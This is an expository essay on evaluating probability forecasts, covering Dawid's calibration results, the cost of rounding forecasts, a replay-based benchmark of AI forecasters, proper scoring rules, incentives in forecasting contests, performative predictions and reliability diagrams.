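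Dawid then lets a forecaster announce any probability each evening, rather than deriving it from a group, and asks what record would discredit the forecaster. To test the forecasts, one picks out a set of days using only information that the forecaster had, such as every Tuesday that followed two wet days. Over many such days, the average forecast should match the share on which it rained. Dawid had proved in 1982 that if two forecasters work from the same information and both pass every test of this kind, the gap between their forecasts must shrink towards zero. So a long enough record nearly determines what the probabilities should be, even though no two days in it were alike.

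The result describes an endless sequence of forecasts. A forecaster could change any finite number of them without failing the test, so the result never determines the probability for one particular day. No method can guarantee in advance that it will pass whatever the weather does. The probabilities also depend on the information used, so a forecaster who knows the wind and pressure should give different ones from a forecaster who knows only whether it rained yesterday. Dawid's view is that an individual event has no objective risk to estimate. We can instead ask whether a forecaster's record is good enough for us to trust the next forecast.

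This helps the ceasefire forecaster because the events in the sequence can be of different types, so the same record can include a ceasefire, an election and a missile test. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* reaches a compatible conclusion about statistical prediction: making many predictions at once reduces the problem but does not solve it for any one individual.

Keynes's weather and Keynes's war therefore differ only in degree. Both are single events, and in both cases the evidence for a probability comes from the forecaster's results on other events. Weather services get these results daily. A political forecaster might collect a few hundred over several years, on questions that vary much more, and someone forecasting the price of copper twenty years ahead would get hardly any in a career.

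### What rounding costs

Researchers can measure whether political forecasts carry real information. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30 per cent, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) open *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* with this episode, then test the usual defence of vague wording, that world politics does not support more precise forecasts.

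They used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, the team that won the IARPA tournaments. The data cover 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. They divided the scale from 0 to 100 per cent into a few categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and compared Brier scores before and after. With three categories, 70, 80 and 95 per cent all become 83.3 per cent. If the differences between forecasts within a category were noise, rounding would leave the scores about the same, and if forecasters were overconfident, it could improve them.

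The categories match ways US intelligence analysts express uncertainty. Phrases such as "we assess" convey little beyond "more likely than not", so they amount to two categories. Low, moderate and high confidence make three, and official lists of terms from "remote" to "almost certain" make seven. The table shows the average increase in the Brier score, and a higher score means a worse forecast.

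| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Trained groups | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 categories | 31.4% | 15.0% | 48.6% | 562.0% |
| 3 categories | 11.8% | 5.9% | 17.8% | 236.1% |
| 7 equal categories | 1.9% | 0.5% | 3.3% | 40.4% |
| 7 official categories (2015) | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 6.1% |

Superforecasters were the project's top 2 per cent in each year. Rounding worsened their scores by such large percentages partly because those scores were very low to begin with. If a forecaster says 98 per cent and the event happens, the squared error is 0.0004. If the forecast is rounded to 75 per cent, the error is 0.0625, or 156 times as much. Rounding also reduced superforecasters' accuracy in the middle of the scale. When Friedman and colleagues used seven equal categories, rounding made the score for superforecasters' forecasts between 29 and 42 per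 cent 7.0 per cent worse.

The results count against Keynes's flat denial, since numbers that carried no information would not get worse when rounded. They give little support to distinctions as fine as that between a 69.5 and a 70 per cent chance of a ceasefire. For forecasters as a whole, rounding exact percentages to seven categories reduced accuracy by 2 per cent or less. Rounding typically improved their most extreme forecasts slightly, which suggests that many people who said 1 or 99 per cent were overconfident. Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of categories at which the loss was no longer statistically detectable. This averaged 6.1 per question, and 11.3 for individual superforecasters, which corresponds to steps of about nine percentage points. These are cautious minimums, because a small real loss can escape detection.

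Forecasters who had an hour's training in probability, or who worked in teams, could usefully make finer distinctions between probabilities. Friedman and colleagues detected no effect of education or numeracy once they controlled for accuracy.

The study provides little evidence about events unlike those in the tournament. Participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and IARPA accepted only questions precise enough for judges to record an outcome. Accuracy on such questions is no evidence that people can forecast the price of copper in twenty years or a crisis that nobody has thought to write a question about. The participants were also volunteers. None of them forecast in words, so the comparison assumes that a reader takes each phrase to mean the middle of its range. Averages over 380 questions also can't show whether a particular forecast of 70 per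 cent should have been 60.

### Replaying a world a thousand times

Checking a single forecast of 70 per cent would require rerunning history many times from the day of the forecast. Dawid considers averaging over repeated histories of the world's weather closer to science fiction than to science. But a player can rerun a computer game from a saved file. In 2017, IARPA proposed judging forecasts about alternative histories by rerunning a simulated world, with reports from games of *Civilization* as the forecasters' evidence.

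In November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to AI forecasters in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They ran a simulated world to a chosen point, saved it, and had a program write a text report on its current state and history, which AI models used to forecast what would happen next. They then restarted the world from the saved state, normally 1,000 times, with different random numbers each time. If a city burns in 300 of 1,000 replays, the probability of a fire from that state is about 30 per cent. Using only 1,000 replays gives a likely error of about one and a half percentage points. The first version of *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), published in June, continued each simulation only once, so it showed only whether an event happened, as in the real world.

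| | Micropolis | FreeCiv | Starsim |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it simulates | A city with no mayor, from the open-source release of *SimCity* | Five computer-run civilizations, in a free version of *Civilization* | An epidemic among 5,000 people |
| Saved states | 30, from 15 cities | 8, one per game | 4 |
| Mid-range questions (probability between 5 and 95%) | 983 | 750 | None |
| Rare-event questions (above 0 and up to 5%) | 940 | 300 | None |
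| Conditional questions | None | 400, each after one revealed fact | 24, each after a vaccination campaign |

The same 24 models took part in all three. Lee and colleagues scored them by excess score, which is the expected score of a forecast minus the expected score of the true probability. For the Brier score, this is the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability, so a forecast of 50 per cent for an event with a true probability of 30 per cent has an excess score of 0.04.

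On mid-range questions the models did reasonably well in Micropolis, where 23 of the 24 beat a constant forecast of 50 per cent and 17 beat a base rate calculated from the other cities. In FreeCiv, no model beat either baseline. The base rate had an excess of 0.074, the best model 0.103 and the average model 0.141, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 38 percentage points. The models' forecasts barely rose and fell with the true probabilities. These comparisons somewhat favour the baselines, because Lee and colleagues chose FreeCiv questions with probabilities spread evenly around 50 per cent, and the base rate used outcomes after turn 60 in the other seven games, which the models did not have.

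Every model overestimated rare events in Micropolis. The true probabilities averaged 1.5 per cent, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30 per cent. More capable models overestimated by less. In FreeCiv, the true probabilities averaged 2 per cent and the forecasts 13 to 34 per cent. The nine models that beat the base rate there gave low probabilities to everything, which made them less accurate on the mid-range questions. Real-world data could hardly reveal this pattern so clearly, because an event with a probability of 1.5 per cent usually doesn't happen, and a forecaster who gave it 15 per cent then looks only slightly wrong.

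In FreeCiv's conditional questions, a model first gave a probability for an outcome, then received one true fact about turns 61 to 90, such as one civilization's loss of three cities, and could revise its answer. The correct answer was the share of replays with that outcome among those in which the fact held. When the fact changed the correct probability by more than 5 points, models revised in the right direction 86 to 94 per cent of the time. But their revisions were the wrong size, and on average they ended up no more accurate than if they had kept their first answers. Most of their error was already in those first answers. A forecaster who knew the true original probability and ignored the fact would have had an excess of 0.015, compared with 0.119 for the average model.

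Lee and colleagues replayed each epidemic in Starsim with 25, 50 or 90 per cent of people vaccinated on day 21, and the models forecast the number of new infections. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that did not account for vaccination. In the version without vaccination, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used only the figures in the report.

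That last comparison matters because the design has a weakness, which is that Lee and colleagues calculate the true probability from the complete saved state but give the models only a summary. The FreeCiv report, for example, contains no map. Suppose two saved games would produce the same report, and a war follows in 20 per cent of replays of one and 60 per cent of replays of the other. If the two games are equally common, the best possible forecast from the report is 40 per cent, which has an excess of 0.04 in both games even though the forecaster has made no mistake. The epidemic equations show that better forecasts were possible from the report in Starsim. FreeCiv has no such check, so nobody can say how much of the models' excess there was avoidable.

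Even the replay probability depends on what the forecaster knows. Once the random numbers are fixed, someone who knew them could forecast the outcome of every replay with certainty. The 30 per cent is the probability for someone who knows the saved state but not the random numbers. This is Dawid's point about information, and it means that a probability of 30 per cent can be correct even in a world without chance.

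The poor FreeCiv scores do not show that AI is poor at forecasting in general. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary event questions. Lee and colleagues tested 24 models, including small and older ones, and requested the lowest reasoning setting that each supported. The benchmark's ranking of models correlated at 0.90 with one leaderboard based on real questions and 0.86 with another, but only 0.37 with a third.

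Lee and colleagues asked for a figure that the outcome should exceed only 25 per cent of the time. In both settings, the figures given were too low too often. Outcomes exceeded them 56 per cent of the time in FreeCiv at 150 turns ahead, and 82 per cent of the time in records of measles in US states from 1928 to 1962 at 20 weeks ahead.

The ceasefire talks happen only once, so we can score a forecast only against that one outcome. Suppose that if we could replay the talks 100 times, 70 replays would end with a signing by 31 March. Forecasts of 60 and 80 per cent would then be equally good, each 10 points from the true probability, but they would get different scores. If the governments sign, the 80 per cent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04 and the 60 per cent forecast gets 0.16, where lower is better. If they do not sign, the scores are 0.64 and 0.36, so the 60 per cent forecast scores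 better.

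## How does a proper scoring rule reward honesty, and when does it fail?

A forecaster has to choose a probability before the outcome is known, so they can only aim for a good expected score. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. It is strictly proper if any other report gives them a worse expected score.

### The two standard scores

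Brier wrote *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) for weather forecasters who had learned they could gain more by "playing the system" than by studying the weather. Suppose an office ranks its forecasters by how often they are right, and it rains on 3 days in 10. A forecaster who knows nothing about tomorrow can say "no rain" every day and be right 70 per cent of the time, but the public never hears that rain is possible.

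Brier's alternative takes the forecast probability f and the outcome o, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (f − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25, and complete confidence in the wrong outcome scores 1. Brier added the squared error for rain to the squared error for no rain, so the scores in his paper are twice as large as modern ones.

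Brier's paper lists ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. Their average score is 0.095 on the modern scale. Always forecasting 30 per cent would have scored 0.21, and always forecasting the climatological rate of 20 per cent would have scored 0.22. The forecaster's score therefore improved a little from recognising that the period was wetter than normal and much more from telling the wet occasions from the dry ones. Researchers at the US Weather Bureau tried the score on experimental six-hour rain forecasts. Brier attributed some of their early complaints to disappointment that they could seldom forecast rain with much confidence.

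The logarithmic score comes from *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1952, reprinted 1992), which grew out of a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society. It uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Lower scores are again better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not. Certainty about the wrong outcome scores infinity, so the choice between the two scores matters most for rare events. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

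### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of a ceasefire is q and reports f. By the forecaster's own lights, the Brier score will be (1 − f)² with probability q and f² with probability 1 − q. The expected score is therefore

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q − 2qf + f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

The last step adds and subtracts q². The term q(1 − q) depends only on what the forecaster believes, so the report can't change it. The term (f − q)² is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

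With the logarithmic score, the expected score of reporting f is −q ln f − (1 − q) ln(1 − f). Subtracting the expected score of an honest report leaves the cost of misreporting:

q ln(q/f) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − f))

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It can't be negative because ln x is never greater than x − 1, and equals it only at x = 1. Inverting the fractions inside the logarithms gives the negative of the divergence, q ln(f/q) + (1 − q) ln((1 − f)/(1 − q)), which is therefore at most (f − q) + (q − f) = 0. The divergence is zero only when f = q, so this score is strictly proper too.

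The table gives the expected scores for a forecaster who believes 70 per cent.

| Report | Expected Brier score | Cost of misreporting | Expected logarithmic score | Cost of misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.09 | Infinite | Infinite |

If q is the true probability and not merely a belief, the same subtraction gives the excess score that Lee and colleagues calculated for AI forecasters.

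Small misreports barely worsen a forecaster's expected Brier score. Reporting a probability 5 percentage points away from one's belief worsens it by 0.0025, and rounding 69.5 to 70 per cent worsens it by 0.000025. The score therefore gives a forecaster a reason to be honest, but hardly any reason to work on refining a forecast by half a point.

The table also shows that two proper scores can disagree about which of two wrong reports is worse. When the true probability is 70 per cent, reports of 50 and 90 are equally bad under the Brier score, but 90 is nearly twice as bad as 50 under the logarithmic score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) compares reports of 90 and 51 per cent for an event with the same true probability. The report of 51 scores better under the Brier score, but 90 scores better under the spherical score, which is also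 strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that more data does not settle such disagreements. In the long run, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will come first under every proper score, but the order of the others can depend on the organiser's choice of score.

A single construction produces all of the infinitely many proper scores. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general theorem, building on work by John McCarthy in 1956 and Leonard Savage in 1971. For a yes-or-no event, the construction uses a curve that shows the best (lowest) achievable expected score for each belief from 0 to 1. For the Brier score, the curve is q(1 − q), an arch that peaks at 0.25. A report of 90 per cent corresponds to the straight line that touches the arch at 0.9. The line's height at each belief is the expected score of reporting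 90 per cent with that belief. At 0.7 the line is at 0.25 and the arch at 0.21, and the gap is the 0.04 in the table. At the ends, the line gives the actual scores, which are 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Because the arch bends downwards everywhere, the line lies above it except where they touch. Any other curve that bends downwards everywhere also gives a strictly proper score. If part of the curve is straight, the score is still proper, but honest reporting ties with some other reports.

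### One event is enough for the proof

The proof uses one forecaster, one belief and one event, so it applies to a ceasefire as well as to rain. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, stresses that propriety is a property of the scoring formula alone. We can check it without data and without assuming that the event has a true probability. The forecaster in the previous section who reached 50 per cent partly by guesswork still expects the best score from reporting 50.

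But honest forecasts can be bad ones, and a handful of outcomes can favour the worse forecaster. Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, list forecasts for the seven games of baseball's 2019 World Series, which the Washington Nationals won by four games to three. They took real forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight and from Las Vegas betting odds, and invented a loyal fan who gave the Nationals a 60 to 80 per cent chance of winning each game. The average Brier score was 0.302 for FiveThirtyEight, 0.295 for the betting odds and 0.274 for the fan. A forecast of 50 per cent for every game would have scored 0.25, better than all three.

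This does not show that the fan knows baseball better. When Choe and Ramdas compared the two real forecasters over 25,165 games from 2010 to 2019, they needed about 10,000 games to say with 95 per cent confidence that the betting odds had been more accurate on average. The two were close in skill, and a larger difference would have shown up sooner. Still, a person who forecasts a few hundred political questions in a career may never supply enough outcomes to settle such a comparison.

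### Changing the scale of a score

Adjusting a proper score for convenience can easily make it improper. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that a score stays proper if you multiply it by a positive constant or add an amount that depends only on the outcome, because neither change affects which report is best.

Taking a square root can. The root of a single Brier score is the absolute error, the plain distance between forecast and outcome, and its expected value is

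q(1 − f) + (1 − q)f = q + f(1 − 2q)

The expected error is a straight line in f, so it is always lowest at one end. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70 per cent expects an error of 0.42 from reporting 70 per cent and 0.30 from reporting 100 per cent. Anyone who believes it is less than 50 per cent should report 0, and at exactly 50 per cent every report does equally well. This measure of distance from the truth therefore rewards forecasters for turning probabilities into a yes or a no.

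The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the AI forecasting benchmark ForecastBench, met this problem when it tried to make Brier scores easier to read. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, point out that few people know what to make of a score of 0.086, because it is in squared units of probability. They proposed the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(average Brier score))

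A higher index is better. Perfect foresight scores 100, and a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 50. A forecaster who gave 70 per cent to everything that happened and 30 per cent to everything that did not would score 70. An index of 70 does not mean that 70 per cent of the forecasts were right.

In the first version of their post, Kučinskas and colleagues wrote that the index was strictly proper because it always rises as the Brier score falls. A reader objected that this is not enough, and that on a single question the index is just the absolute error with its direction reversed. The institute agreed, removed the claim and added a correction dated 5 March 2026, which thanks two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti.

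The distortion shrinks as the number of questions grows. Suppose a forecaster believes that each of several independent events has a 70 per cent chance, and wants the highest expected index. With one or two questions, the best report is 100 per cent for each, and with three it is about 87 per cent. Kučinskas and colleagues calculated that with ten it is very close to 70 per cent. This happens because luck changes the average Brier score less when the average covers more questions. If luck did not change it at all, the report that gave the lowest expected Brier score would also give the highest expected index. This holds only if the questions are largely independent, since ten questions about the same ceasefire would behave more like one.

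The correction left the ranking of forecasters on ForecastBench unchanged because the institute averages the Brier scores before taking the root, and a lower average always has a lower root. Taking the root of each question's score before averaging could change the ranking. For example, seven of ten events might happen after an honest forecaster gave each a 70 per cent chance and a bold one gave each 100 per cent.

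| | Honest (70%) | Bold (100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Brier Index, root taken after averaging (higher is better) | 54.2 | 45.2 |
| Root taken for each question, then averaged (higher is better) | 58 | 70 |

The last row puts the bold forecaster first.

Skill scores, which meteorologists use to measure improvement over a baseline such as climatology, have a similar problem. Gneiting and Raftery warn that they are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that, for skill scores based on the Brier score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. A weather service with thousands of forecasts can therefore ignore the problem, but a tournament with a dozen questions should not pay people by skill score.

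### Prizes for first place

A strictly proper score gives people a reason to be honest only if they want a good score, and many want to beat other people instead. The Good Judgment Project paid for its superforecasters to travel to a conference, and Netflix offered $1 million to the team that best predicted how its users would rate films. Witkowski and colleagues note that organisers like prizes for the best forecasters because one large sum attracts more attention than many small payments and is simpler to pay.

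In their example, two people forecast one event. Ann (names added here) believes it has an 80 per cent chance of happening, and Ben believes 90. If both are honest, Ann wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20 per cent chance. If she says 95 per cent instead, she wins whenever the event happens, so her chance of the prize rises to 80 per cent. Lying worsens her expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1825, but the prize depends only on whether she scores better than Ben.

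Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analysed forecasters who care partly about their score and partly about doing better than a rival. They should typically exaggerate their forecasts towards 0 or 100 per cent, so people with well-judged beliefs can look overconfident. This may also explain why, in the rounding study by Friedman and colleagues, moving the most extreme forecasts slightly towards the middle tended to improve them. Some of the people who said 99 per cent may have been overconfident, while others may have exaggerated because they wanted to become superforecasters.

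Andrew Landgraf reasoned this way when he won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, to forecast the US college basketball tournament. He explained afterwards that he had modelled both the games and what the other contestants were likely to submit, and had then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that honesty does not always win, even in a contest with many questions, where luck is often said to cancel out. In their counterexample, one forecaster is far better informed than the rest and gains by being too cautious. Suppose she knows the favourite in each of 32 events and knows that each favourite has a 90 per cent chance, while her rivals know nothing and say 50 per cent throughout. If she honestly says 90, she beats them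 only when more than 70 per cent of the favourites win, but if she says 70, she needs only more than 60 per cent. The cautious report worsens her expected score, but it protects her large lead against a run of bad luck. Monroe and colleagues compare this to a team that slows the game down once it is in front.

They also found that two forecasters stay roughly honest when both think they can win and neither knows much about what the other will report. They expect this to apply to contests with a moderate number of questions, such as geopolitical tournaments. With a very large number of questions, the better forecaster takes a clear lead and is again tempted to protect it by misreporting.

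Witkowski and colleagues looked for a contest that would remove the temptation altogether. They first proved that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. Such a contest has only finitely many results, while a forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, so some misreports must do as well as the truth. Their solution is to draw the winner by lottery. With n forecasters and one event, each forecaster's chance of the prize is

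1/n + (1/n) × (average Brier score of the others − own Brier score)

Everyone starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls with performance. A forecaster's report affects only the last term, so she maximises her chance of winning by minimising her expected Brier score, and the proof that honesty is the best strategy applies again. Ann now estimates her chance of winning at 50.5 per cent if she says 80 and 49.4 per cent if she says 95.

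Those two numbers also show that the lottery hardly favours the better forecaster. With 100 contestants, a single lottery can never give anyone more than a 2 per cent chance of winning. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues therefore hold one lottery per question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100 per cent as the number of independent questions grows. Honest forecasting remains the best strategy as long as learning about one question would not change a forecaster's mind about another. Several questions about the same war would not meet this condition.

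Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no significant competition that has used the question-by-question lottery or a later variant that adds random noise to the final result. They attribute this to the reliance on chance. A contestant with the best score would understandably resent losing a draw. The lottery also needs far more questions to find the best forecaster. The number required grows slightly faster than the number of contestants, whereas in an ordinary contest with honest entrants it grows only with the logarithm of that number.

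To keep luck out of the choice of winner, Srinivasan and colleagues propose WOMAC, which scores each forecaster against a weighted combination of the other forecasters' predictions instead of the outcome. The weights are chosen afterwards to fit what happened. Suppose an event with a true probability of 5 per cent happens. A forecaster who said 6 per cent gets a terrible Brier score, but does well under WOMAC if the combined estimate is 4 per cent. On data from real forecasting contests, WOMAC scores predicted people's performance on other questions better than ordinary scores did. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that, under fairly broad conditions, honest reporting is an equilibrium if the organiser can score everyone against the true probabilities, meaning that no contestant gains by misreporting while the others are honest. They have not proved that honesty is optimal under WOMAC, which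 has to rely on the combined estimate being close enough to the true probabilities because those are not available for real events.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

The proof that a proper scoring rule rewards honesty assumes that q stays the same whatever forecast f the forecaster chooses. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy made this assumption explicit in 1956 by requiring that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the event. Researchers call a forecast performative if it influences the event.

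Suppose negotiators read a well-known forecaster and work harder for a ceasefire if they think it is likely. The chance of a signing is 20 per cent if the forecaster says 0 per cent, 80 per cent if the forecaster says 100 per cent, and in general 0.2 + 0.6f, where f is the forecast written as a fraction. Only a forecast of 50 per cent matches the chance after publication, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The earlier formula for the expected Brier score still holds if q is the chance after publication.

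| Forecast f | Chance after publication q | Uncertainty q(1 − q) | Misreport (f − q)² | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.2275 | 0.01 | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.2275 | 0.01 | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The only forecast that matches the probability it produces has the worst expected Brier score. The forecaster can now affect the uncertainty term, because an extreme forecast makes the outcome more predictable. This improves the expected score by more than the penalty for being 20 points off. Forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent get the same expected score, although one makes peace four times as likely as the other does.

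Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this happens more generally. They call a self-consistent forecast a fixed point and treat it as the standard of honesty. They prove that for every strictly proper score, there are situations with exactly one fixed point where another forecast has a better expected score. They then suppose that the way the chance responds to the forecast is drawn at random from a wide range of smooth possibilities. The probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point is then zero, leaving aside forecasts that rule out some outcome completely.

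Weakening the forecast's influence on the event reduces the error but does not remove it. If the chance is 0.6 + 0.2f, where f is the forecast, moving the forecast by 10 points moves the chance by only 2. The self-consistent forecast is 75 per cent, but the forecast with the best expected Brier score is about 83 per cent, which makes the chance about 77 per cent. For yes-or-no events scored with the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the gap between forecast and chance is at most half the strength of the influence, or 10 points here. In their simulations, some cases reached this limit for influences of up to 0.5. In another 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common.

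Their example of a bank run shows how much harm such an incentive could do. A newspaper publishes the probability that depositors will rush to withdraw their money, and readers act on it. Under their formula, the forecast is accurate only if it is 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A forecast of 10 per cent would leave the bank fairly safe, with an expected Brier score of 0.09. But if the newspaper announces that a run is certain, the chance of one becomes 94.6 per cent and the expected score improves to 0.054, so a forecaster who cared only about the Brier score would announce a certain run even though this would probably ruin the bank.

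A forecast can also make the event less likely, as a successful warning should. Suppose hospitals will overflow with probability 0.9 − 0.5f, where f is the forecast probability, because officials prepare more thoroughly when the forecast is worse. A forecast of 60 per cent is self-consistent, since it leaves the chance of overflow at 60 per cent. Lowering the forecast to 57.5 per cent improves the expected score by only about 0.001, but it does so by understating the danger, and it raises the chance of overflow to about 61 per cent.

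For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues found proper scores that bring the best report as close to self-consistent as one likes, provided that the strength of the forecast's influence has a known limit. However, they prove that any scores that can do this must have stakes that vary enormously along the probability scale. In their example, an expert stands to gain millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had earlier constructed a simple class of scores that avoids rewarding manipulation, but the model covers only yes-or-no events and particular forms of influence.

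Changing how forecasters arrive at the number may work better than changing the score. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the forecaster take as given the chance that results from the current forecast, find the best report for that chance, and repeat. In the ceasefire example, a first forecast of 90 per cent leads to a chance of 74 per cent, so the next forecast is 74. That leads to 64, then 59, and the sequence settles at 50. The forecaster never counts the new number's effect on the event, and so gains nothing by pushing the outcome towards certainty. If there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one the process reaches, and it could still be the one that is bad for the bank.

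A prediction market with many small traders has a similar effect. Oesterheld and colleagues show in a model that the price ends up close to a fixed point, because no single trader moves it enough to influence the event. The model does not cover a trader with enough money to move the price, for example on a ceasefire contract.

A forecast of tomorrow's rain doesn't affect whether it rains, so a weather service can use the Brier score without concern. Influence can become a problem when the forecast is about how people respond to the weather, such as how many will be stranded by a flood they were warned about. Elections lie somewhere in between, and it is uncertain which way a forecast would influence the result. News of a likely victory might attract donors to a candidate or persuade supporters that they don't need to vote.

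A climate projection is partly protected from the effects of people's responses to it because it is conditional on an assumed emissions path. If governments respond by leaving that path, their decision does not change how much warming the path would have brought.

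## What does calibration show, and how many outcomes does it take?

A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.228 may have stated the wrong percentages or been poor at telling wet days from dry ones. The average does not show which, but we can find out by comparing the stated probabilities with how often the events happened.

### Building a reliability diagram

The first step is to group the forecasts by their stated probability and count the outcomes in each group. Here is an invented record of 100 rain forecasts.

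| Forecast | Days | Wet days | Share of days that were wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 80% | 40 | 24 | 60% |

A reliability diagram plots one point for each row, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of wet days on the vertical axis. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. These points form a flatter line, which indicates overconfidence, because it rained more often than forecast when the forecasts were low and less often than forecast when they were high. A line steeper than the diagonal means the forecaster was too cautious.

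US weather forecasters have been well calibrated. In 1977 Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported on more than 17,000 rain forecasts issued in Chicago over four years. The observed frequencies were close to the stated probabilities across most of the scale. Political forecasters can do well too. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore and colleagues (2017) examined three years of the IARPA tournaments. Forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, and the excess was largest among the most confident forecasts. The rounding study by Friedman and colleagues gave similar evidence.

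### Splitting the Brier score

Suppose a group of forecasts all state the probability f, and the event happens in a share a of the cases. By the algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper, with the observed share in place of the forecaster's belief, the group's average score is

(f − a)² + a(1 − a)

The term (f − a)² is zero if the stated percentage matched how often the event happened. The term a(1 − a) measures how mixed the outcomes in the group were, and it does not depend on the forecaster's percentage.

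In 1973 Murphy split the second term further by comparing each group with the overall frequency of the event, ā:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + outcome uncertainty

- Calibration error is the average of (f − a)² over all forecasts.
- Discrimination is the average of (a − ā)² over all forecasts. Murphy called it "resolution".
- Outcome uncertainty is ā(1 − ā), which the forecaster cannot affect.

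It rained on 40 of the 100 days in the table, so the outcome uncertainty is 0.24. The calibration error is 0.020 and the discrimination is 0.032, so the forecaster's score is 0.020 − 0.032 + 0.240 = 0.228. Someone who said 40 per cent every day would have scored 0.24. The forecaster could tell wetter days from drier ones well enough to score 0.208, but lost more than half of that 0.032 advantage by being overconfident.

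*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) gives an example of why calibration is not enough. It rains on every odd day and never on an even one. The table gives the long-run scores of three forecasters, and the outcome uncertainty is 0.25 for each.

| Forecast on odd days | Forecast on even days | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
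| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

The first two forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps you decide whether to take an umbrella. The third is badly calibrated but far more useful than the second.

The same thing can happen with event questions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 100 questions, each asking whether a particular cardinal will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1 per cent is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the hundred is elected. Another gives 10 per cent to each of five front-runners and 0.5 per cent to each of the other 95, and one of the five wins. This second forecaster has the better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099) but looks miscalibrated, because 20 per cent of the forecasts made at 10 per cent came true. That may not be a real fault, since only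 one cardinal can win and the observed share among the five front-runners had to be either 0 or 20 per cent.

### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that some procedures guarantee calibration in the long run whatever the weather does.

The guarantee depends on randomness. If it rained whenever the forecast was below 50 per cent and stayed dry otherwise, no fixed rule would be calibrated. Foster and Vohra's forecaster therefore draws the forecast at random, so that the weather cannot depend on the draw.

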